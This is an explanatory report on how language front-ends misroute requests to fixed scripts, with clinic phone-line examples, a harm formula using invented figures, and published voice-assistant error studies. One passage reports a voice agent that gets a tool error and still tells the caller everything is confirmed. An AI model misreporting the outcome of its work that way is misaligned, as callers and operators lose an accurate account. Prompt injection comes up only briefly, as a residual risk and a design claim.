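# Misrouted Requests in Language Front-Ends to Fixed Decision Logic

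## What is a language front-end on fixed decision logic?

A language front-end is software that turns free-form speech or text into an input that a fixed set of rules can accept. These rules, the fixed decision logic, are scripts, flowcharts or tables of conditions that people wrote and checked beforehand, and they always give the same output for the same input. Voice assistants and phone lines at banks and clinics can work this way. The user speaks freely, the front-end picks one workflow from a fixed set, and that workflow runs as written.

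Routing is the choice of which workflow handles a request. Misrouting means sending a request to a workflow that does not fit it, including when no available workflow fits. Engineers can test every workflow before launch, but they cannot list every sentence a caller might say, so a common view is that the remaining risk comes from routing. Testing that hypothesis requires telling routing errors apart from other errors on the same call, and following one call through the system helps show the difference.

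A clinic's phone line is a useful example because automated receptionists are already on sale. NHS North East London's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026), a policy statement for family doctors' practices, describes suppliers whose automated call handlers can answer several calls at once. It tells practices to carry out their own clinical safety checks and to keep other routes open for patients who struggle with automated systems.

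### One call, step by step

A clinic's phone line might have five scripts: emergencies, repeat prescriptions, appointments, test results and opening hours. A caller says, "My chest feels tight and I need my tablets."

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual voice agent as a cascade in which a recogniser turns the audio into text, a language model reads the text and chooses what to do, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. Everything after the recogniser depends on the transcript, which does not always match what the caller said. Voice activity detection, which estimates when the caller has stopped talking, sometimes splits one sentence into two or three messages. If this caller pauses after "tight", "and I need my tablets" may arrive as a separate message.

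Next the front-end classifies the intent, which is a category of request. In this design each intent leads to one workflow. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) describes the traditional task as mapping a query to an action, such as giving a stock answer or running a pre-configured flow. The example sentence contains two intents, an emergency and a repeat prescription, so a router that can return only one label has to drop one of them.

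Some designs allow several intents per request. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, built a health assistant in which a model returns up to four intents from a list of 29, and a fixed table maps each one to a handler. A few intents, including the refusals, run alone and override the others. Most of the handlers are themselves language models, so their answers can vary even though the table is fixed. A clinic line would benefit from a similar precedence rule, so that the emergency script always overrides the prescription script.

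The chosen script needs facts such as who is calling, which medicine they mean, or when the tightness began. Engineers call the blanks for these facts slots. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the chatbot software company Rasa, gives the example "I need a taxi to the station", which yields the intent of booking a taxi and a destination with the value "station". On the clinic call, "my tablets" doesn't name a medicine, so that slot stays empty and the prescription script has to include a question to fill it.

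The script then runs. NHS Pathways, the system of linked questions that non-clinical call handlers use in England's urgent-care phone services, is a real example of medical decision logic. NHS Pathways' *How it works* explains that questions about life-threatening problems come early, covering consciousness, breathing, choking, fitting, and conditions that callers often name correctly, such as a heart attack. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. Otherwise, the handler moves to a body map and selects a pathway by the caller's main or worst symptom, and each answer determines the next question until the call reaches an endpoint.

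The NHS's *Heart attack* page gives one instruction for chest pain that feels tight or like squeezing, which is to call 999. The caller has not used the word "pain", so a careful emergency script would first establish whether they are in pain and leave the tablets until later.

Long before anyone attached speech software to fixed logic of this kind, a person had to do the routing. The NHS website 111 online uses the same algorithm as the 111 phone service. It has about 120 topics and handles one symptom at a time, so users with several symptoms have to pick the one that bothers them most. A language front-end makes that choice instead of the user.

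The last step is the reply, typically a prewritten sentence with gaps for the slot values, which the synthesiser reads aloud. NHS England's *Example phone messages and call scripts* provides the human equivalent for family doctors' practices, with questions for the receptionist to ask in a set order. One of its sample recordings opens by telling anyone with a medical emergency to hang up and dial 999. Callers hear this before their request is classified, so it doesn't depend on correct routing.

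### Why the decision stays in fixed rules

A language model could run the whole call, choosing each question as it went. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against this for any task whose structure is known in advance. In ordinary code, a branch runs if and only if its condition holds. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so if it chooses the sequence of steps, that sequence is sampled too. If each choice is right with probability $p$, and the choices are independent, then all $n$ choices are right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, twenty steps give about 82%. A better model raises $p$, but the errors still compound. Qi and colleagues do not extend the argument strongly to open-ended work such as brainstorming, where there is no known structure to write down. The argument is also weaker for a short clinic call. In such a call, code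 removes the compounding and leaves one uncertain choice, the choice of script.

People can also read rules and test them. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) gives the example of a line of server-monitoring code that checks whether memory use exceeds 0.9, which has exactly one interpretation. Similarly, a clinician can read a chest-pain script line by line, and a tester can feed it every combination of answers and note where each one ends. The 2025 paper confines the model to bounded sub-tasks, such as classifying the user's intent, inside a workflow that code controls. Qi and colleagues add that a test can hold the model's reply constant and check the code around it, which separates the part that always behaves the same from the part that may not.

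The set of possible actions is also closed. In the Rasa design, the model's commands can start a flow or fill a slot, but they cannot edit or remove flows. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious user cannot override the business logic by slipping instructions into a message. That seems right, since a front-end confined to five scripts cannot make up a dose. But it can still start the prescription script for a man who is having a heart attack, and the script will run without error.

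### Three kinds of router

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. In Dialogflow CX, Google Cloud's tool for building phone and chat agents, a developer writes at least 10 to 20 training phrases for each intent, and machine learning extends the list to similar wordings. The classifier then gives candidate intents a confidence score between 0.0 (completely uncertain) and 1.0 (completely certain). For the example call, it might return 0.7 for repeat prescriptions and 0.6 for emergencies. Google Cloud warns developers that the score for the same phrase may change at any time, because of retraining or a change in the implementation. As a result, a sentence that once reached the right script may later fail to reach it, even if nobody has changed the script.

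A similarity router skips the classifier and looks for the stored example closest to the new request. Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar (2026), in *KumbhDoot*, describe one for pilgrims at a mass gathering in India, with about 520 example questions in English, Hindi and Marathi under 26 intents. An encoder $\phi$ turns each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) of length one, built so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The router compares a request $q$ with each stored example $x_i$ by multiplying their two lists number by number and adding up the products:

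$$s_i = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(x_i)$$

The router outputs the intent of the nearest example, the one with the largest $s_i$, and keeps that $s_i$ as the confidence. This score measures closeness and is not a probability. There is always a nearest example, however far away. On the clinic line, the nearest example could easily be "I need my tablets", which matches half of what the caller said word for word.

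Sakalkar and colleagues' system checks for emergency phrases before routing a request, and sends any match down a rule-based fast path. But their published algorithm first searches previously answered questions, so a request close enough to one of them would get a stored answer before the emergency check ran.

In the newest form, a language model chooses from a fixed set of options. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-automation system whose routing prompt allows the model to output one of four labels, using at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The Rasa model has a wider range of commands. It can start flows, fill slots, clarify between two flows or hand over to a person. Bocklisch and colleagues prefer this to a flat list of intents because people describe situations more often than tasks. For example, "I lost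 my wallet" could be a request to block a card or to replace one.

Products also mix the forms. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* describes how developers can use a language model either as the main router or only when the older classifier's confidence is low. In both modes, the model is limited to the intents the developer configured.

What a language model returns is text, and a label in text carries no probability. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, describe the usual ways round this. The developer can prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, or run the same request several times and count how often each label comes up, or read the probability that the model assigned to the label's token, which some commercial services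 do not reveal. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) gives a formula for that last method. If $z_j$ is the model's raw score for label $j$, then

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

where the sum runs over the allowed labels only. Suppose the raw scores are 3 for repeat prescriptions, 2 for emergencies and 0 for each of the other three scripts. The probabilities come to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.03 each. The paper takes as its confidence the gap between the top two, here 0.42. Since the formula leaves out everything that is not on the menu, the five numbers add up to one even when the caller wants something the clinic has no script for.

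### When the system declines to route

A system can decline to route a request automatically, which is called abstention, instead of acting on its best guess. The fallback is what the caller then gets, which may be the question again, a choice between two options, or a person. Under the simplest rule, which *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) states for question-answering models, the system acts when its confidence is at least a threshold $t$ and abstains otherwise. Dialogflow also uses a threshold, and matches a fallback intent when no intent reaches it, as Google Cloud's *Intent matching* explains. Human call handlers have a similar rule in NHS Pathways, where a handler who cannot identify a single main or worst symptom should seek clinical advice.

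Abstention matters most for out-of-scope requests, which Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) define in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* as queries that fall into none of the system's supported intents. Developers cannot collect examples of every such request, because callers might ask for anything, but they can add a few as negative examples. Google Cloud suggests doing this for a room-booking agent so that it does not treat "I'd like to buy a book about rooms" as a booking, but warns that a negative example can also block requests the agent should accept.

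### Where the call can fail

The clinic line can let a caller down in six ways.

| Failure | What happens | On the clinic line |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | The transcript differs from what the caller said | "My chest feels tight" becomes "my chest feels right" |
| Misrouting to a wrong workflow | A fitting script exists, but the router picks another | The transcript is perfect, but the word "tablets" tips the call into repeat prescriptions |
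| Acceptance of an out-of-scope request | No script fits, and the router picks one anyway | A caller wants to know if ibuprofen is safe with her tablets, and lands in the script for ordering more |
| Needless fallback | A fitting script exists, but the system abstains | "Same as last month, please" scores below the threshold, and the caller waits for a receptionist |
| Extraction error | The right script gets a wrong or missing fact | The tightness began this morning, after a cold last week; the front-end records "last week" |
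| Rule error | The right script gets the right facts and the outcome is still bad | The emergency script sends an ambulance only if the pain has spread to the arm |

The ambulance script is wrong because the NHS lists tight chest pain and spreading chest pain as separate reasons to call 999. No improvement to the front-end would help that caller.

Some of these failures are harder to see than others. When the system falls back needlessly, the log records the transfer to a receptionist. But the caller with the tight chest asked for tablets, gets them, and may hang up satisfied, while the log shows a completed order. This is a silent misroute, a failure the system does not detect and so does not record.

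Errors can also spread beyond the row where they began. Mishra and colleagues open with a caller who wants to move a parcel delivery. The recogniser garbles one digit of the tracking number. The model picks the right operation, passes on the wrong number before the caller has agreed to the new date, gets an error back, and tells the caller that everything is confirmed. The routing was correct throughout. The bad digit is a recognition error if classified by where the trouble started, and an extraction error if classified by what reached the workflow. The false confirmation is a fault in the reply, which a prewritten script would make only if its own rules were wrong. Two honest reviewers could therefore classify the same call differently.

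## Why would risk concentrate at the routing step?

Risk may concentrate at the routing step because designers can test every path through a script before launch. If they do this well, the script gives the right outcome on every input they wrote it for, so any remaining error must start with the front-end passing it some other input. Qi and colleagues recommend writing the branches in code, but this does not make the understanding of language any more certain.

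Tools for checking workflows have the same limit. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that examines the graph of steps before the workflow runs. It can flag a dead end or a missing human approval, but it cannot establish that a model interpreted the user's intent correctly.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

The argument also depends on routing errors being hard to notice. A crash attracts attention, but a correct script started for the wrong caller still asks sensible questions and produces a well-formed result. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, warn that a mistranslated question gets a correct answer to the wrong question. In their sample program for university admissions, a model turns each question into an operation, a programme and an applicant, and the rules run the request only if all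 three are on closed lists. Suppose Nora, who has a place, asks whether she got in, and the model fills in Tomas, the other name on the list. Every check passes, the rules correctly find that Tomas has no place, and Nora reads that she is not admitted. This is an extraction error, but a routing error can be just as hard to notice. If Nora asks what the entry requirements are and the model picks the admission check, she reads that she is admitted.

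Closed lists keep out malformed requests. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, found that strict input formats reduced malformed calls to software tools but did not reduce valid but inappropriate ones. This evidence is weak because they tested only one very small model, which solved none of the tasks.

A similar problem occurs in formal verification. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) built checkers that accept a solver's answer only with a proof, and proved the checkers correct. One solver, Sundance, ignored the commands in its input file that withdraw an earlier assumption, so it found and proved a contradiction that the file no longer contained. Philipp's checker for that proof format correctly accepted the proof because it was valid, although it was about a different problem from the one in the file.

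The best evidence that faults cluster at such boundaries comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers and whose core code had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code connecting the core to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. They found none in the proved protocols after more than eight months of searching. One of the eleven resembles a misroute. A client's request contained a line break followed by a second command, the connecting layer let the second command through, and later requests for one item returned the value of another.

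Sixteen bugs in three prototypes is a small sample, and the two specification bugs are really rule errors. The same study includes a comparison that is less helpful to the routing argument. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found that only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. Most were in storage and management tools. The researchers caution against comparing the two sets of counts directly, but the figures suggest that knowing where the remaining bugs are reveals little about how many there are. Similarly, a clinic that verifies its scripts learns where the remaining failures cannot be, but still doesn't know how much harm the router does.

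### Adding up the harm

Comparing routing with the other failures takes a sum of rates multiplied by harms. Let $f_i$ be the share of calls with true intent $i$, $p_{ij}$ the probability that the router sends such a call to workflow $j$, and $C_{ij}$ the average harm when it does. Let $i = 0$ stand for requests that no workflow fits. The average harm per call is then

$$H = \underbrace{\sum_{i \ge 1}\sum_{j \ne i} f_i\, p_{ij}\, C_{ij}}_{\text{wrong workflow}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \ge 1} f_i\, p_{ii}\,(e_i E_i + r_i R_i)}_{\text{right workflow}} + \underbrace{f_0 \sum_{j} p_{0j}\, C_{0j}}_{\text{no workflow fits}}$$

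$e_i$ is the rate of extraction errors on correctly routed calls and $E_i$ is their average harm, while $r_i$ and $R_i$ are the corresponding rate and average harm for rule errors. Misrouting covers both the "wrong workflow" and the "no workflow fits" sums. Recognition errors have no separate term because each one counts under the misroute or wrong fact it causes.

The formula also leaves out needless fallbacks. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) writes operational risk as an average loss of the same general form. He argues that needless deferral can be the less harmful mistake because it usually triggers a review, while acting on a case that needed review may trigger an action nobody has justified.

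The grid of costs $C_{ij}$ is a standard device. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, says that all its entries must be measured from one fixed baseline, and shows that a well-known loan dataset breaks this rule. The dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. The baseline in the formula above deliberately varies with the caller. It is the outcome the caller would have got from the right workflow with correct facts and sound rules. $H$ therefore measures avoidable harm, so a patient who dies despite a prompt ambulance adds nothing to it. That is acceptable for comparing failures, but the total does not describe how callers fare overall.

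The figures in this example are invented. A phone line takes 100,000 calls and sends 6,000 of them to the wrong script. For 5,980 of those callers, the mistake causes 1 unit of harm each, roughly the nuisance of ringing back. The other 20 calls are emergencies, and misrouting them causes 1,000 units each. Misrouting therefore causes 25,980 units of harm. The remaining 94,000 calls reach the right script, but a rule error affects 0.5% of them (470 calls) and causes 50 units each, or 23,500 in all. Misrouting accounts for 53% of the total harm. The table changes one figure at a time.

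| Invented case | Misrouting | Rule errors | Extraction errors | Misrouting's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 25,980 | 23,500 | 0 | 53% |
| Rule errors on 1% of correctly routed calls | 25,980 | 47,000 | 0 | 36% |
| 17 misrouted emergencies instead of 20 | 22,983 | 23,500 | 0 | 49% |
| Wrong facts on 1% of correctly routed calls, at 20 units | 25,980 | 23,500 | 18,800 | 38% |

Three calls in 100,000 can determine which failure does more harm. The 20 emergencies make up 0.02% of all calls but 77% of the misrouting harm, and a reviewer who listened to 1,000 randomly chosen calls would probably hear none of them. In the last row, misrouting is still the largest source of harm but no longer accounts for most of it, so whether it is "most harmful" depends on how that term is defined.

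The costs are at least as uncertain as the rates. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026), which tests routing with unequal costs, states that its cost entries are invented units, not estimates of real losses. Chandrasekaran leaves each user to supply the costs. Anyone who quotes a share of harm for a real system should be able to say where the costs came from.

### Four meanings of "dominant"

Calling misrouting the dominant failure may mean that it is the most frequent failure, the most harmful, the one people are least likely to notice or repair, or the one engineers could reduce the most. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, even for the same phone line.

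In the invented example, there are 6,000 misroutes and 470 rule errors. If the rule-error rate doubles, misroutes still outnumber rule errors by more than six to one, but their share of the harm falls to 36%.

Reducing the number of misroutes can increase the total harm. Elkan's rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most probable one. Suppose 100 callers say something like "My chest feels tight and I need my tablets", and 66 of them want a repeat prescription, 24 have an emergency and 10 want something else. Suppose also that a missed emergency counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a needless run of the emergency script as 5, and any other misroute as 1. Sending everyone to prescriptions misroutes 34 callers, for a total loss of 24,010 units. Sending everyone to the emergency script misroutes 76 callers, more than twice as many, but the total loss is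 only 380 units.

Whether anyone notices an error depends a good deal on the caller. A woman who wants the opening hours and hears a question about her medicine will probably object, and the Rasa design that Bocklisch and colleagues describe can handle corrections and cancellations mid-task. Many of the 5,980 minor misroutes would be caught this way. The 470 callers affected by a rule error hear questions that suit their problem, so they have little reason to complain. In this sense, rule errors could easily be the dominant failure.

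Automatic checks also miss many errors. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built with the automation tool n8n, notes that a model step can run successfully and still send a customer's request to the wrong channel. *FOL-Proof* (2026) examined language models' translations of text into formal logic. On one test set, 1,288 of 3,000 translations were malformed, which a parser detects at once. Two language models acting as judges accepted over 96% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones, so they would have been nearly useless for catching plausible misreadings. But this result concerns misreadings in general, and doesn't show that a wrong intent is harder to catch than a wrong date, which can be just as well-formed.

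How much harm can be prevented depends on the fix. In the invented example, adding one question to a faulty script might halve the rule errors and prevent 11,750 units of harm. Retraining the router to remove a tenth of all misroutes, spread evenly, would prevent about 2,600. On those figures, fixing the rules is the better choice, even though misrouting does more harm. But a routing rule that sends every request mentioning the chest to the emergency script might catch 15 of the 20 misrouted emergencies, preventing 15,000 units of harm minus the harm from false alarms.

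*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports a related result about which tasks should get extra computation. Directing it at the tasks where errors would do the most harm worked best when that harm varied widely between tasks and the extra computation improved the answers. On a set of financial questions, it improved them very little. Errors were much easier to reduce in the software that Fonseca and colleagues studied, where a test kit aimed at the unproved parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. But those parts came to only a few hundred lines of code, while a language front-end has to handle anything a caller might say.

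### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the rules and facts are right, every need has a script that covers it, and callers can describe what they need. Each of these conditions can fail separately.

Correct routing still leads to bad advice if the rules are wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe an engine that their company, Aethis, built to decide whether people qualify under legal rules. They guarantee only that the engine executes the rules correctly. If a language model has turned the law into a wrong rule, the engine will apply that rule every time. Proofs also fail to catch requirements that nobody wrote down. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines in one verified system so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the proof still passed because the specification did not require the filter. Philipp's work supplied the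 example of a valid proof of the wrong problem, but Philipp names specifications as the remaining risk once machines have checked everything else.

Better routing can also increase the harm from bad rules, because the rule-error term in the formula is multiplied by $p_{ii}$, the probability of correct routing. With perfect routing in the invented example, all 100,000 callers would be exposed to the 0.5% error rate, and rule errors would cause 25,000 units of harm instead of 23,500. The improvement would still be well worth making because it removes 25,980 units of misrouting harm, but it would not be if the rules in one script were bad enough.

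Wrong facts can do as much damage as a wrong route. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested this by changing one detail in a model's first call to a software tool, such as replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days, while keeping the tool and format correct. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered run executed without errors, the rise was 44.7 percentage points, so misrouting is evidently not the only mistake that can cause a wrong answer without triggering an error. When three language models judged the same pairs, they put the rise at only 2.5 points, partly because their reference texts described the task and did not contain the answer. The tools were simulated and the models were older ones that failed about half the tasks even without the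 change, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic.

The coverage assumption fails whenever a caller wants something the designers never considered. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), a paper on voice agents for debt collection, cites earlier work in which deployed voice systems broke down because of transcription errors and because users took paths the designers had not anticipated. In *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow*, Zhang, Daireaux and Alyaev (2026) describe how systems that translate text into a fixed vocabulary force an unsupported concept into a nearby category that does not suit it. On a phone line this counts as misrouting, because the router accepted a request it should have declined, and the router is responsible for the resulting harm. But even a perfect router could only decline the request, and the caller would still have no script because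 the menu's designers did not provide one.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) takes a similar view of a proposed system that would let railway signalling engineers query and edit data in plain language while formal rules check each edit. The residual risks it lists include missing or wrong rules, changes in the model's ability, and malicious instructions in the engineer's input.

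Callers may also leave out the most important information. Suppose the man with the tight chest says only "I need my tablets", because he thinks the tightness is indigestion. Routing him to the prescription script fits his words but is a dangerous misroute given his need. Zhang and colleagues recommend a clarifying question when required information is missing, but nothing in his sentence looks incomplete. A safety question at the start of the prescription script might reveal the symptom where a better classifier would not.

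### When the claim becomes true by definition

The phrase "the inputs it was written for" can make the argument impossible to refute. For example, the faulty script sends an ambulance only if chest pain has spread to the arm, so a man whose pain has not spread gets none. A defender of the routing claim could reply that the designers wrote the script for spreading pain, so the router should not have sent him to it. If a script's proper inputs are simply the ones it handles well, the same reply works for every rule error, and all bad outcomes count as misroutes. The clinic would also retrain its router when it should correct the script.

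Simpson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion by similar reasoning. In their benchmark, every applicant's details arrived as ready-made fields, so there was no free-form language to misread. They conclude that when execution is guaranteed, trust depends only on the quality of the rules. People will find the remaining risk in whichever part they don't take as given, the rules or the reading of language, and neither conclusion rests on a measurement of that risk.

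The line between routing and extraction also depends on how designers divide the logic into workflows. *FloCA* (2026) tested GPT-5 on following troubleshooting flowcharts, where the model has to match each reply to a branch. When the system asks "Can you check if a fusible link has blown?" and the user answers "Yes, I can check that", the user has agreed to look but has not reported a blown link. A model that confuses the two takes the wrong branch inside the right flowchart. If the designers had made each branch a separate workflow, the same mistake would count as a misroute. A clinic could therefore cut its misrouting rate without making callers any safer, by merging its five scripts into one that starts with a branching question.

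A fair test therefore requires settling these boundaries before anyone looks at the outcomes. The designers can write down which callers each script is meant to serve and which choices count as routing. If the emergency script is meant for callers with "any chest pain", the man whose pain has not spread was routed correctly, and the failure to send him an ambulance is a rule error.

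## Where do voice assistants and dialogue systems actually fail?

Most published counts of failures by pipeline step come from voice assistants. None of the studies has a category that exactly matches misrouting, so each count has to be interpreted before it can be used to assess the routing claim.

### A month of Alexa in fifteen homes

In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 homes for four weeks. Most of the participants were over 70. Amazon's usage logs typically miss failed attempts to wake the speaker, so the researchers built a recorder that started when the speaker's light came on and stopped ten seconds after it went off. They coded 2,552 turns, each a request and its response, and found errors in 632 (25%).

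| What went wrong | Errors | Share of errors | Fixed on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition: Alexa heard the words correctly but the response did not fit | 204 | 32% | 27% |
| Limitation: a correctly heard request got a stock apology | 130 | 21% | 11% |
| A correctly heard request got no response | 57 | 9% | 18% |
| Unexplained system failure | 15 | 2% | 27% |
| Speech recognition, all types | 154 | 24% | 32% |
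| User mistakes, such as the wrong wake word | 72 | 11% | 39% |

Intent recognition errors are the largest category, but they include more than misrouting. One man asked whether Alexa had any memory of what he told it, and it misrouted the question, replying that it had found no sticky notes. The same man asked which cancer aspartame causes according to recent literature from the US drug regulator, and heard a general account of how cancer arises. That request may have been routed correctly but answered badly. A woman responded to a ringing reminder with "I took my medicine" and got an apology, which is closer to a needless fallback. The researchers coded all three as intent errors.

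Of 88 failed reminder requests, 69 were attempts to stop a ringing reminder, often with a phrase like "Thank you" or "I got it". These attempts make up a third of the 204 intent errors if the researchers coded them like the medicine example. The 32% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of errors in which Alexa misrouted a correctly heard request.

Retries also raise the error totals. The woman with the medicine reminder needed four attempts, so her request counts as three errors. Mahmood and colleagues grouped each error with its retries, which reduced the 632 errors to 346 separate problems. Participants eventually solved 160 of these (46%) and made no second attempt at 108.

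The next try repaired 27% of intent errors and 32% of speech errors, but with 204 cases in one group and 154 in the other, the gap could easily be chance. Limitation errors were much harder to repair, probably because rewording a request can't add a function that Alexa lacks. Alexa itself started a repair, for example by asking for the rest of an incomplete request, after only 29 of the 632 errors.

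Participants noticed about 80% of the breakdowns, judging by what they said or did next. They reacted verbally to 18% of intent errors, but to only 4% of cases where the device had not listened at all, which suggests that a wrong response was easier to notice than silence.

These figures describe an older kind of assistant. In 2025 Amazon began moving customers to Alexa+, a version that runs on large language models. The study gives a small hint of what such a change might do, because halfway through it the researchers added a function that passed questions to ChatGPT. People in only four of the homes used it, and 20 of their 64 exchanges went wrong. All five intent errors occurred when someone was trying to leave the function. Most of the other errors came from listening, transcription or system faults. The intent errors suggest that requests are misrouted when users move between the old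 system and the new one, but 20 errors are too few to be sure.

### How the sample changes the ranking

In an earlier study, *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants* (2017), Sano, Kaji and Sassano found that speech recognition was the most common cause of error. They selected 1,000 pairs of requests from a commercial Japanese assistant in which the second request looked like a rewording of the first, and a developer of the assistant labelled each pair. Among pairs with an identifiable error, speech recognition accounted for 57%, language understanding (including wrong intents and wrong slots) for 31%, and unsupported requests for 1.4%.

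Sano and colleagues contrast this with figures Sarikaya published in 2017 for another assistant, where language understanding caused the most errors (24%), speech recognition caused the fewest (12%), and unsupported requests accounted for 14%. They attribute the difference to sampling, because Sarikaya's figures cover all kinds of requests while theirs cover only those that users reworded, and people who are told that an assistant cannot do something tend to give up rather than reword the request.

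The developer checked for speech errors first, so a misheard request that then went to the wrong function counts as a speech error. The language-understanding step recovered from only 1.2% of speech errors, so nearly all of them caused problems in later steps. Using the 57% in the harm formula above would require splitting it by what each error led to (a misroute, a wrong fact or a fallback), which cannot be done with the published labels.

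In *FPI*, Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022) at Amazon used a similar rule on a far larger set of about 11.5 million requests to a commercial assistant in eight languages. Annotators marked each request as correct or assigned it to the first stage that failed. One stage covers only the choice of topic and intent, so failures there are about as close to misrouting as any published category. The paper doesn't report the share for each stage.

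The study shows how hard routing errors are to recognise. It compared ordinary annotators' labels with a more carefully checked set, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that get flagged, and has a maximum of 100. Ordinary annotators scored 62 on speech errors but only 44 on topic and intent errors. A model that saw only the text of the request scored 3 on topic and intent errors. Its score rose to 19 when it also saw the assistant's response, and to 29 when it saw the turns before and after. Misroutes are hard to detect from the request alone, and what the user does next is a useful clue.

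The way a large assistant is organised makes misrouted requests harder to track down. According to *Error Detection in Large-Scale Natural Language Understanding Systems Using Transformer Models* (2021), separate teams train separate classifiers for music, films, weather and so on, and update them at different times. Presumably a song request could start going to the wrong place after another team updates its classifier.

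Khaziev and colleagues also treat unsupported requests differently than the home study does. In their example, a user asks the assistant to make a sandwich and it replies that it doesn't know how. They count this as the system working as designed. The home study counts apologies of this kind as errors, and they make up 130 of its 632.

### What a fallback log leaves out

Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant for elderly and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. Its 18 skills include making emergency calls, logging blood pressure and answering general questions. The watch used Dialogflow to classify intents and fell back whenever the confidence score was below a threshold, which happened on 6 to 7% of requests over six months. The researchers removed duplicates, empty transcripts and mid-dialogue replies,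 then labelled the remaining 3,030 utterances.

About 71% of the utterances that triggered a fallback in this log were not meant for the watch, including one from the standard health warning in German medicine adverts. Another 24% (731 utterances) clearly requested a skill the watch had, 3% (103) clearly requested something it could not do, and 2% (58) were unclear. Excluding the utterances not meant for the watch, 82% asked for something it could have done.

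The labels record what the user wanted, but not which of several steps failed. In one case, the recogniser transcribed "Puls messen" (measure pulse) as "Pultmessen", which is not a word, so the classifier was arguably right to abstain.

The fallback log misses silent misroutes because it records only low-confidence requests. If a user asks to phone her doctor, but the classifier assigns high confidence to setting a reminder to phone her doctor, the watch sets the reminder and the log doesn't record the request.

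As a rough estimate, if 6.5% of requests fall back and 24% of those fallbacks are needless, about 1.6% of all requests fall back needlessly. The other 93.5% pass the threshold. If only 1.7% of those went to the wrong skill, silent misroutes would be as common as needless fallbacks, and no one could detect them from the log. The 24% comes from unique utterances. The figure for all traffic is probably somewhat lower, because the share of accidental activations rose when Schneider and colleagues ran a classifier over all 7,857 original records.

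They also tested whether a second, two-stage classification could recover the requests that fell back. The first stage separated intended speech from accidental activations, and the second chose between the 18 skills and two fallback labels. In both stages, converting each utterance to an embedding and classifying it with a simple statistical model worked best.

| Method | Accuracy, intended or accidental | Accuracy, choice of skill or fallback |
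|---|---|---|
| Best embedding classifier for each stage | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 | 88% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 64% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 88% | 76% |

The language models in the table received instructions but no worked examples. Adding examples in the first stage helped Gemma slightly, but made Qwen treat almost everything as intended, and its accuracy fell to 45%. In the second stage, giving each model a shortlist of five likely intents made all three less accurate, possibly because the right one was sometimes missing from the list.

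The simple classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from labelled utterances in the same log. The language models were small and had their reasoning turned off, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models available in 2026. The utterances were also unusually difficult, since the live system had already failed to classify any of them.

Schneider and colleagues rate two errors as high risk: sending a request to the wrong skill and acting on speech that was not meant for the watch. They rate a needless fallback as low risk because it leads only to one clarifying question. But they count every error equally when they measure accuracy. Many of the confusions were between similar skills, such as daily news and knowledge search, where a wrong choice may matter very little to the user.

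In one utterance in the data, the user said not to bother with the emergency function by voice and asked for a joke instead. A crude safety rule that placed an emergency call whenever it found the word "emergency" would have misrouted that request.

### Wrong task or wrong details

Few studies distinguish doing the wrong task from getting its details wrong. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez, 2023) summarises one that does, a 2021 study of Siri and Google Assistant by Motta and Quaresma. The assistants did a different task from the one requested 40 times, added wrong details to an appointment 33 times, captured nothing 27 times, cut the user off 19 times and misheard words 12 times. Doing a different task was the most common of these errors, but by only seven cases, and an assistant can do the wrong task because it misheard the request.

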